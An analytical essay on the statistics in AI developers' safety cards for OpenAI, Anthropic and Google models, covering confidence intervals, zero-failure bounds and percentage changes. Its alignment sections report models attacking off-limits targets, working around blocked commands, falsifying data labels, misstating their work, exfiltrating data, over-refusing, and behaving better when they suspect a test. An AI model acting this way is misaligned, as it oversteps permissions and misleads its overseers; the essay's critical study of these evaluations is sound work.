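Checking the categories one at a time can also miss a decline that is spread over many of them. For example, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking and said that the regressions in most categories were not statistically significant, but didn't say which ones were. GPT-5.5 scored lower in six of the nine categories in the main table, all four image categories and all three simulated mental-health tests, or 13 of 16 comparisons. If the models were equally safe and each comparison were a coin toss, 13 or more lower scores would happen about 1% of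 the time.

That calculation overstates the evidence somewhat. GPT-5.4 had perfect scores in two categories, so GPT-5.5 could only tie or do worse there. OpenAI also found a fault in the score for hate. Leaving out those three comparisons gives 10 falls in 13, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The categories may not be independent either, and a test chosen after seeing the numbers is weaker evidence than one planned beforehand. Still, the results lean toward a small general decline, and category-by-category significance tests are poor at detecting one.

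The extremism score fell from 100% to 92.5%, tied with hate for the largest drop in the main table. This drop would be statistically significant with only about 80 prompts per model, so extremism may well be one of OpenAI's unnamed exceptions.

OpenAI's footnote about the hate score shows another limit of these statistics. The score fell from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, so the grader had marked acceptable answers as failures. OpenAI left 86.8% in the table without printing a corrected score, and didn't say whether it had checked GPT-5.4's results for the same mistake. If a developer investigates only the drops, its comparisons will be biased toward the new model, because grading errors in that model's favor will go uncorrected.

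### What "not significant" leaves open

Like "comparable" in Anthropic's cards, "not significant" may mean only that the test was too small to show a difference. For example, if an older model gives safe responses to 95% of 200 prompts and a new one to 93% of another 200 (illustrative numbers, not OpenAI's), the standard error of the difference is √(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.93 × 0.07/200), or 2.4 points. The 2-point drop therefore has a 95% margin of ±4.7 points.

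The fall isn't statistically significant, because the interval runs from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 6.7 and so includes zero. But at the unfavourable end, the new model would fail more than twice as often as the old one. If the true fall were 2 points, a test of this size would find it significant only about 13% of the time.

OpenAI says Astra's regression on hateful images "is not statistically significant". That may be correct, and it would be reassuring if the test used thousands of prompts. With only 200, it would be very weak evidence about whether Astra handles such images worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says Astra generally improved on the image tests in the same table, so a general decline is less likely than it was for GPT-5.5. To judge the result on hateful images, though, readers need the confidence interval for the difference between the two models.

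OpenAI reported a decline in its biology results better. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an acceptable response to 98.9% of benign biology requests and Astra to 97.8%, so the share of wrongly refused requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. The change would be statistically significant with roughly 1,000 requests per model. OpenAI calls it a slight regression in over-refusals and reports it alongside a large gain on severe requests, from 94.3% to 99.8%. Readers can judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile without relying on an unexplained statistical test.

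These calculations don't work for some of Astra's other results. On a test of cybersecurity requests in ordinary chats, Astra averaged 0.970 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.983. The grader scores each response between 0 and 1, and OpenAI averages the scores over three sources of conversations, giving each source equal weight. The formula for the margin of a simple rate doesn't apply to this average, and an outsider would need the spread of scores within each source to calculate a margin.

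### The jailbreak tests

OpenAI has changed its jailbreak tests too often for the scores to be compared from GPT-5 through Astra. For GPT-5, it inserted known jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing) into harmful requests. OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking as generally on par with o3, although its failure rate on illicit requests was 0.5%, compared with 1.5% for o3. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI switched to attackers that adapt over a long conversation. For Astra, it reported both a test with adaptive attackers and a new test with a fixed set of attacks.

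The table for the fixed test has the best statistical reporting of these tables because OpenAI printed a labelled 95% confidence interval for every score. The scores below are the percentages of attacks each model resisted.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6 to 8.1) | 97.3% (95.6 to 98.7) | 73.8% (69.1 to 77.9) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4 to 13.5) | 98.2% (96.8 to 99.5) | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.2) |
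| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6 to 25.7) | 94.7% (92.5 to 96.8) | 77.0% (72.5 to 81.0) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2 to 53.3) | 98.3% (96.9 to 99.5) | 89.3% (85.7 to 92.0) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9 to 64.1) | 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4) | 87.5% (83.8 to 90.5) |

Judging by the intervals, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is far larger than chance would explain in every category. Its 4-point lead over GPT-6 Luna on cybersecurity is within the margin of about 4.5 points, assuming the two sets of results are independent, so the order of those two models is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on high-risk biology, where the score fell from 11.5% to 5.8%, more than the margin of about 4 points.

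The widths of the intervals imply roughly 360 to 400 attacks per category. All ten scores for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are consistent with multiples of 0.25 percentage points, as they would be with exactly 400 attacks. OpenAI doesn't say how it calculated the intervals. It may have used two methods, though the choice makes little difference at this sample size. The intervals for the two newest models extend further toward 50% than away from it, as Wilson intervals do, while those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are nearly symmetrical.

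The intervals do not account for larger problems with the test. OpenAI generated the attacks by instructing other models to jailbreak GPT models, and it says that low scores for the older models are expected because the prompts were designed to beat them. Part of Astra's lead of up to 91 points therefore comes from the choice of attacks. To test whether Astra had merely learned to resist the attackers it trained against, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had kept out of training. This was a useful precaution, but OpenAI did not report separate scores for the two halves, which would have shown whether Astra resisted the new attacker as well as the familiar ones.

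In the stricter adaptive test, an attacker gets several attempts and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them, so its success rate falls as the number of attempts grows. Astra improved on earlier models here too, against attackers that OpenAI says were quite different from the ones used in training. This result is stronger evidence than the gap on the fixed test that Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

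OpenAI has continued to publish cards since. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and October 2026 updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### The HealthBench correction

HealthBench is OpenAI's public test of medical conversations, in which a grader scores each answer against criteria written for that conversation. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI replaced Astra's HealthBench scores because of "a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". Astra's corrected scores are 64.7 on the version for clinicians, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 58.3 on the main version, against 57.0 for Sol.

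A confidence interval around the uncorrected score would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have been narrow and centred on the wrong value. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, so if scores varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 30 points (an illustrative figure), the 95% margin would be about 0.8 points. Rerunning the test with the same settings would have reproduced the mistake.

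OpenAI recorded and dated the correction both in the change log and above the table, which is good practice. But it did not describe the misconfiguration or keep the old scores beside the new ones, so a reader who has only the current card can't tell how large the error was or whether it made Astra look better or worse.

Changes in how OpenAI ran HealthBench had affected scores before. In March 2026 it reported a score of 62.6% for GPT-5.4, less than a point below GPT-5.2. In April, after what it called an update to its implementation of the test, GPT-5.4 scored 55.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.7%, a gap of 5 points. GPT-5.4's average answer had also shrunk from 3,311 characters to 2,275. A new grader can't shorten a model's answers, so the model's version or settings must have changed too.

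In September OpenAI revised only Astra's scores, which suggests that the misconfiguration hadn't affected the older models' scores. OpenAI may have reused the older models' earlier results or run those models with the correct settings. Rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra's exact configuration might have exposed the error before release, because OpenAI already knew roughly what Sol should score.

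## Zero rates and ratios in GPT-6 Astra's honesty and alignment tests

In the alignment section of the Astra card, OpenAI tests whether the model respects limits on what it may do and whether it reports its own work honestly. Several of Astra's failure rates are exactly 0%, and OpenAI gives two honesty results as ratios, "4x" and "10x". A rate of 0% may only mean that the test was too short to catch a failure, and a single additional failure can change a ratio a great deal.

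The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on four of these tests. OpenAI ran the first three at maximum reasoning effort and without the safeguards it adds to the models in its products.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Trying to get past a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Working around a barrier such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
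| Honeypot | Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions that the model found on the board | 52% | 0% |

Auto-review is a second model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that checks risky commands and blocks those it judges unsafe. The honeypot test was prompted by a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI took the hardest exercises and planted a second target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. Astra left it alone and solved the assigned exercise 1.3% of the time.

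OpenAI doesn't state the number of runs behind any of these rates, though some of its other percentages imply a minimum.

### What zero failures can rule out

If a model's true failure rate is p and a developer runs n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, because any higher rate would make zero failures even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

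By the rule of three, zero failures in 100 independent trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval puts half of it there, which raises the bound from about 3/n to about 3.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

For Auto-review, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports rates of 0.29% for Sol and 0.00% for Astra on what appears to be the same test, counting only the runs in which the model got past the block. As with GPT-5.4's rounded scores, we can work out the minimum number of runs from Sol's rate, which is 339 here. If Astra also had 339 runs, its true rate could be as high as 0.9%.

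Sol's 5% rate of attempts would then be about 17 runs against none for Astra, a difference too large to be chance. The 0.29% in the launch table would be a single run, and if the models were equally safe, a single failure would fall on Sol half the time. Three failures in about 1,030 runs would also round to 0.29%, and all three would fall on Sol by chance one time in eight.

The honeypot test probably had a similar number of runs. When OpenAI repeated it on 22 September with slight changes, Sol solved the assigned exercise in 0.3% of cases, a rate that is only possible with at least 286 runs. If Astra had that many, the upper bound on its rate of attacking the planted target would be about 1%.

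### Why related trials weaken the bound

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. If a test has 1,000 runs, 20 on each of 50 tasks, and the model always does the same thing on a given task, the effective sample size is 50 and the upper bound is 6% instead of 0.3%.

For cases in between, a standard formula from survey sampling divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 runs count as about 95 independent runs, and the bound is about 3%. A developer that observed no failures can't estimate ρ from the results, because every outcome is the same. The estimate has to come from earlier tests or from a model that sometimes fails.

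Late in September, OpenAI added results, including counts, for dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other accounts. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks, and no attack succeeded. Treating all 16,600 attacks as independent gives an upper bound of 0.018% on the attack success rate. If an agent that resists the first attack in a run will resist the rest, the test contains only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. The appropriate bound presumably lies between these two, which differ by a factor of more than 160.

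In another dots test, OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of "0.00%" across 151 tasks. A single failure would have raised the rate to 0.66%, so the two decimals suggest far more precision than the test had. The upper bound on the true rate is about 2%.

The honeypot test is more seriously limited because, according to OpenAI, it covers only two planted services. However many times the model encountered them, they are a sample of two for judging how Astra treats off-limits infrastructure in general. If the model either always or never attacks a given service, two clean results can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that it would attack as many as 78% of such services.

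Grading also matters more when the count is zero, because a single mistake changes the result. When OpenAI repeated the Auto-review and honeypot tests with longer time limits for the dots appendix, the grader flagged one Astra run in each. OpenAI reviewed both by hand and ruled them false positives. That may well be correct, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone reviewed Sol's flagged runs by hand too, or checked the runs the grader passed for missed failures. If a grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

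### Several figures for Sol, and a gap that survives them

OpenAI published five figures for Sol on the honeypot test in three weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), released on 1 September, reported that Sol "attempted to access" the planted targets in 56% of tests. Two days later, the launch post reported that it "went beyond the authorized target" in 48% of cases, while the card reported that it mounted a substantial attack 55.4% of the time. In the 22 September version, Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%.

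OpenAI doesn't explain the difference between 48% and 55.4%. The launch post may count successful attacks while the card counts attempts, since the later gap between attempts and successes, 6.6 points, is close to this 7.4-point difference. The reasoning setting may also differ. According to a note in the launch post, its scores are the maximum at any effort, but it isn't clear what "maximum" means for a test where lower is better. Two separate sets of about 300 runs could also differ by 7 points by chance alone.

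The comparison with Astra holds whichever figure for Sol is right. If Astra attacked the planted targets at the lowest rate given for Sol, it would have about a 1 in 700 chance of completing even ten runs without an attack. With 286 runs for each model, the true gap would be more than 40 points. Noise can't explain a difference that large, but the results don't show whether Astra's own rate is zero, one in a thousand or one in a hundred.

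The same goes for the warnings test, where Astra still worked around the barrier in 19% of runs. If each model had only 100 independent runs, the gap between 64% and 19% would be 45 points, with a margin of error of 12 points. Readers can also learn more about Astra from this rate than from the zeros, because there is something to estimate. OpenAI notes that the situations are mostly low-stakes and that its safeguards would plausibly stop many of these attempts.

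### The zeros in the workplace tests

OpenAI also tested the models as agents in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and project-management software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but they could always be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must ask the user before acting. The table shows the share of runs with each kind of bad outcome.

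| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
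| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Astra's seven zeros here are not equally informative. On security weakening without the policy, if each model had 100 runs, Sol would have failed about eight times and Astra never, which is good evidence of an improvement. On circumventing restrictions, Sol's rates of 0.4% and 0.2% would fit two failures and then one in about 500 runs each. If Astra and Sol were equally safe and had two failures between them, Astra would have none a quarter of the time.

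Astra's service-disruption rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3% when OpenAI added the policy. The policy is an instruction to the agent to be more careful, so it is unlikely to have caused the increase. More likely, one or a few failures happened to fall in the second set of runs rather than the first.

OpenAI writes that showing the policy to the models reduced the rate of bad outcomes further. Sol's overall rate fell sharply, from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, a difference that would be statistically significant only with about 15,000 runs in each condition. The policy may do very little for Astra, at least on these tasks.

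### Ratios of rare events

The coding-deception test counts false statements in a model's final report on its work, such as a claim to have checked something it never checked. In the second honesty test, the task calls for a web search but the search tool is missing, and a model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. OpenAI says that Sol's rate exceeds Astra's "by 4x" on the first test and "by 10x" on the second, but its text gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of trials.

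Suppose an old model fails 10 times in 500 trials and a new one fails once in 500 (invented numbers). The ratio of the failure rates is 10. Because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, statisticians calculate its interval on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/10 − 1/500 + 1/1 − 1/500), or about 1.05, and 1.96 times that is 2.05. Since e^2.05 is about 7.8, the 95% interval runs from 10 ÷ 7.8 to 10 × 7.8, or about 1.3 to 78.

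Nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio is due to the 1/1 term, which comes from the new model's single failure. With one more failure the ratio would have been 5, and with none it would have been infinite. The formula is rough at such small counts, but exact methods don't make the interval much narrower. The difference between the two rates is more stable, at 1.8 percentage points with an interval from 0.5 to 3.1.

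The precision of the "4x" ratio depends on the counts. If Sol made false statements in 200 of 500 reports and Astra in 50 of 500, the interval for the ratio would run from 3.0 to 5.3. If the counts were 20 and 5 of 500, it would run from 1.5 to 10.6.

The missing-search result shows how much a ratio can change. The main text gives a ratio of 10, but the dots appendix gives failure rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra at maximum reasoning effort, a ratio of about 49. OpenAI had slightly updated the test between the two results. If Sol also failed about 78% of the time on the first version, Astra must have failed about 8% of the time. The gap between the models would then have grown from 70 to 76 percentage points while the ratio grew fivefold.

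OpenAI repeated the search test with four different time limits, and Astra's failure rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%. Dividing Sol's 77.8% by those rates gives ratios from 24 to 31. If every version of the run had the same number of trials, the smallest number that fits all the published percentages is 365. In that case, Astra failed 6 times at maximum effort and 12 times at its worst time limit, a difference that could be due to chance. The interval for the headline ratio would run from about 21 to 105. Any value in that range is a very large improvement, though its exact size is uncertain.

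A third honesty claim has less support. In the launch post, OpenAI says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, and gives rates of 4.2% and 12.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the card has barely any details about this benchmark and omits the number of test items. The interval for the ratio would run from about 1 to 9 with 100 items per model, and from about 2 to 4 with 1,000.

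### Results with published counts

The card includes counts that two outside testers reported to OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put Astra in a simulated research project, where it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%, with a 95% interval of 0.11% to 0.27%). Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs (with an interval of 27% to 46%).

Apollo's result also shows that a small test can easily miss a rare behavior. Had Apollo run Astra only 100 times, as it did Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels, and the card would probably have shown 0%. In 20,000 further runs with prompts that explained the harm of inaccurate data, Astra falsified nothing. If those runs were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate under those prompts.

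The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises and counted the runs in which it attacked systems outside the exercise. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%, interval 9.5% to 15.2%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%, interval 0.1% to 1.4%). OpenAI's honeypot test also measures whether Astra goes beyond its target in a hard hacking exercise, and its count was zero. The setups differ in many ways, so the results don't contradict each other, but the 0% rate can't be treated as a general fact about Astra.

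OpenAI gives full counts for one of its alignment tests. It took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its employees, had each model redo the last step, and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, a reduction that OpenAI reports as 53%. The interval for this reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-6 Sol, with 42 flags against 66, OpenAI reports a 36% reduction, and the same calculation gives an interval from 6% to 57%.

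The monitor may be a bigger problem than chance. OpenAI says it judged misbehaviour by reading the models' chains of thought (their written reasoning), and that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases and 40% of Astra's (again invented numbers), the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and the improvement would almost vanish. Nothing published shows that the difference in detection is that large, but the interval doesn't account for any difference.

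### The limits OpenAI added on 9 September

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the card to caution that observing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. For the honeypot test, OpenAI added that the zero is "limited evidence about other tasks". It also explained that it built the Auto-review and warnings tests after Astra's training had finished. OpenAI says it didn't create honeypot exercises to train the model for the honeypot test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

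The card's opening summary now also mentions the limitations caused by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI's 3 September safety overview makes the same claim of better alignment without that qualification.

Evaluation awareness is the most important of these useful additions, because running more trials doesn't correct for it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass any number of trials. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Apollo found it in 50.6% of Astra's runs at maximum effort and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way.

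*GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review of the card, treats the zeros as a warning sign. The reviewer would have welcomed a 50% to 75% fall in the number of attempts, but argues that a sudden drop to almost none, in situations where the model would certainly be caught, is what one would see if the model had learned when to hold back. Isaac King replied that the reviewer would have read any number as bad news.

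The objection has some force, since the zeros fit both explanations. But Astra failed openly on other tests, working around 19% of the warnings and attacking outside targets in 12% of the UK institute's runs. It often considered that the institute's runs might be simulated, so a model that hid its misbehaviour whenever it suspected a test should have done better on them. This is some evidence against the reviewer's reading, though Astra might still hold back only when the trap is obvious.

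### Honesty in the Claude Opus 5 card

Anthropic describes the rise in made-up factual claims from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 as slight. It also reports a "surprising number" of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Its summary gives no range for either result.

A small rise in made-up answers, such as a hypothetical increase from 20% to 22%, would be statistically significant only with about 3,200 questions per model. The net score on AA-Omniscience is noisier than a simple count of correct answers, because a switch from right to wrong lowers it by two points instead of one. If a model gets half of 1,000 questions right, gets 30% wrong and declines the rest, the margin of error is 3.1 points for its share of correct answers and 5.4 points for its net score.

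Anthropic gives labelled intervals for MASK, while OpenAI's text reports "4x" with no range for its deception tests. However, Anthropic's intervals cover each model separately, not the difference between them. Two models near 90% on the 904 public prompts would need to differ by about 2.8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, unless Anthropic compared them prompt by prompt.

Anthropic's card also reports zero counts without denominators. Internal monitoring of Opus 5 found attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It found no cases of deliberate underperformance, malicious action or evasion of oversight. By the rule of three, a count of zero supports a rate below 0.01% only after about 30,000 independent completions. Anthropic's staff probably generate far more than that, but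 many completions come from the same session or task and so aren't independent, and Anthropic's summary doesn't give the total.

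## Google's Gemini model cards and their percentage changes

In its Gemini model cards, Google reports automated content-safety results only as changes from an earlier Gemini model, such as a 4.1% rise in policy violations. It doesn't give either model's rate, the number of prompts or an uncertainty interval.

The safety table in a recent card has five rows. Three cover violations of Google's content policies (on hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, for example), one each for text prompts, prompts in several languages and prompts that contain an image. The fourth covers the tone of the model's refusals. The fifth covers unjustified refusals, which are close to what Anthropic calls over-refusals. In 2025, the fifth row instead covered how well the model followed instructions.

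Google gives more detail about its models' capabilities than about their safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for a fast, cheap model, lists scores for five models from four companies on more than a dozen capability benchmarks. Google has also published labelled intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's virology results.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash in spring 2025

By April 2025, AI governance experts had criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety document. Google then published a six-page model card, but one expert found its safety information "meager", according to Fortune.

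At the end of that month, Google published a technical report on a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Violations had risen by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on prompts with images, compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A Google spokesperson confirmed by email that the new model did worse on both tests, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, which relayed a TechCrunch story.

Google attributed part of the rise to false positives (acceptable responses that the grader marked as violations), but admitted that the model sometimes produced violating content when a user explicitly asked for it. Google described a natural conflict between following instructions on sensitive topics and complying with its safety policies.

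Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 26 June, when the finished model replaced the preview. Its figures were worse than the earlier ones. Violations were up 8.7% on text prompts and 12.9% on image prompts, and the multilingual test showed a 1.55% rise instead of the earlier 0.49% fall.

The June card compares the preview with the finished model, but the comparison may not be fair. Google writes that it used improved tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Yet the preview's text and image figures are the same as in April. If Google copied them, some of the apparent worsening between April and June could be due to the new tests.

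Google gives three reasons why the losses should not cause concern. It had trained the model to follow instructions more closely, and the model's instruction-following score rose by 33.5% over Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google staff also reviewed the flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or "not egregious", and mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative writing such as historical fiction. Finally, in separate assurance tests, whose prompts Google withholds from the model's developers, it found that the model's safety performance was similar to Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

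The assurance tests are the best evidence for Google's explanation, because a large real decline should have shown up in them too. But Google gives no numbers for these tests, so "similar" could mean a difference of several points.

The manual review is harder to interpret because Google groups false positives, which aren't violations, with "not egregious" responses, which are real violations that Google considers mild. Its statement would be true whether 10% or 90% of the flagged responses were false positives. Google doesn't give the number of responses it reviewed or define "egregious".

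False positives also can't explain a whole rise unless they became a larger share of the flags. Suppose the grader flagged 5.0% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses and 13.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's (invented rates that differ by 8.7 points). If 60% of the flags were wrong for both models, the true rates would be 2.0% and 5.5%, and the newer model would still break the rules 2.7 times as often. If the older model's share stayed at 60%, about 85% of the newer model's flags would have to be wrong to explain the whole rise. That is possible because a model that engages with more sensitive requests gives the grader more borderline text to misjudge. Google could settle the question by publishing the share of flags that were false positives for each model.

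### What a percentage change leaves out

A 10% rise in violations could be an increase from 1.0% to 1.1% of responses or from 20% to 22%. The first adds one violation per 1,000 prompts and the second adds 20. The smaller change is also much harder to distinguish from noise. By the standard sample-size formula, it becomes statistically significant at about 80,000 prompts per model, compared with about 3,200 for the larger one. Tests of those sizes would still miss the true change about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 163,000 prompts per model in the first case and 6,500 in the second.

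The 10% could also mean 10 percentage points, a rise from 1% to 11%. In the 2.5 Flash card, Google describes its figures as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which most naturally means percentage points. The phrase is easy to misread. The OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary in which the model produces "4.1% more unsafe text", as if the change were relative.

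The prompt counts in the table are roughly the number per model at which each change would become statistically significant. They depend heavily on how the change is interpreted and on the baseline, which is missing.

| Gemini 2.0 Flash's violation rate, if it was | After a relative rise of 4.1% | Prompts needed | After a rise of 4.1 points | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04% | 460,000 | 5.1% | 130 |
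| 5% | 5.2% | 89,000 | 9.1% | 300 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 19,000 | 24.1% | 780 |

The changes in Google's earlier cards are probably in percentage points, judging by its later ones. In July 2026 Google headed the column "percentage point increase/decrease", and in August it marked most of the figures "pp".

On that reading, chance is unlikely to explain the 2.5 Flash results. A rise of 8.7 points would be statistically significant at any baseline with about 250 independent prompts per model, and Google's automated tests probably use more than that. It is still unclear how serious the rise is, because that depends on the baseline. From a baseline of 1%, violations would have become almost ten times as common, but from 20% they would have increased by less than half.

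A change in percentage points gives a minimum for the higher of the two unreported rates, because neither can be below zero. Google's grader must have flagged at least 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses to the image prompts, though the true violation rate could be lower because of false positives. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) reports a fall of 10.4 percentage points in unjustified refusals, so the grader must have counted at least 10.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses in that test as unjustified refusals.

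### "Slight", "similar" and "outperforms"

The next table gives the changes for six Gemini releases in percentage points. It includes two Google DeepMind cards from July 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. A plus sign means more violations or more refusals, so it always marks a worse result.

| Model | Compared with | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Unjustified refusals |
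|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash preview, April 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 | Not given |
| 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | Not given |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite, July 2026 | 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +5.32 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |

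Google calls the 5.32-point rise in unjustified refusals for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite "slight" and explains that the model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics to remain safe. This caution probably also partly explains why its text violations fell by 8.14 points. The trade-off may be a good one, depending on the baselines. If the older model wrongly refused 2% of borderline requests, the new one would wrongly refuse more than three times as many.

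Google doesn't always describe gains and losses consistently. It wrote that Gemini 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor on content safety, where text violations fell by 1.35 points. The model also had a much larger gain on the multilingual test, so this claim doesn't rest on text alone. A few weeks later, Google wrote that Gemini 3.7 Flash "performs similarly", though text violations had risen by 1.17 points. If the text test was the same both times, the rise undid nearly all of the earlier fall.

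Google's safety claim for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) claims that the model outperforms its predecessor on safety, but text violations rose by 0.10, which Google labels "non-egregious". Image violations fell by 0.33 and unjustified refusals by 0.08. If the violation rate started at 5%, a fall of 0.33 points would be statistically significant only with about 32,000 prompts per model. Without the number of prompts, readers can't rule out that all three changes are noise.

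Google reports no change for images in three consecutive rows, which is odd. If two models each had a 5% chance of breaking the policies on each of 1,000 prompts, their failure counts would match exactly only about 4% of the time. The most likely explanations are that the models now have almost no failures on this test or that the test is very small. If the models almost never fail, Google could easily show it by publishing the failure rate.

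Google writes that it expects variation in its automated tests, "which is why we review flagged content". Manual review can catch grading errors and show how serious the violations are, but it can't show whether a one-point change would appear again in a second run with different prompts.

The 2026 cards also give less detail about the review. All three summer Flash cards repeat the sentence about false positives and non-egregious losses, even though two of those models had no rise in violations on any of the three safety tests. The cards omit the 2025 explanation of which requests caused the losses and false positives. "Losses" may refer to individual failures rather than declines, but the repetition makes it hard to tell what the reviewers found for each model. The August card also has a leftover footnote that gives Gemini 3 Flash as the baseline for tone, while the column heading gives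 Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Why Google might publish only changes

Google doesn't explain in the 2.5 Flash card or in the three Flash cards from summer 2026 why it leaves out the two rates behind each reported difference. It warns that revised tests make results incomparable across cards, which is a good reason to retest the older model and report the difference but doesn't justify omitting the rates. Anthropic and OpenAI also rerun some older models.

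Google may worry that readers would mistake a failure rate on difficult prompts for the failure rate in everyday use. OpenAI has the same problem and handles it with a warning, which Google could also do.

Google's warning about changed tests also means that readers can't add up the published changes across several models. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports a fall of 3.9 in text violations from Gemini 3 Flash. Adding this to the other changes from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.7 Flash gives 8.7 − 3.1 − 3.9 − 1.35 + 1.17, which would make the newest model 1.5 points worse than the 2.0 model of early 2025. Because that sum isn't valid, the cards can't show customers whether the Flash models have become safer since then.

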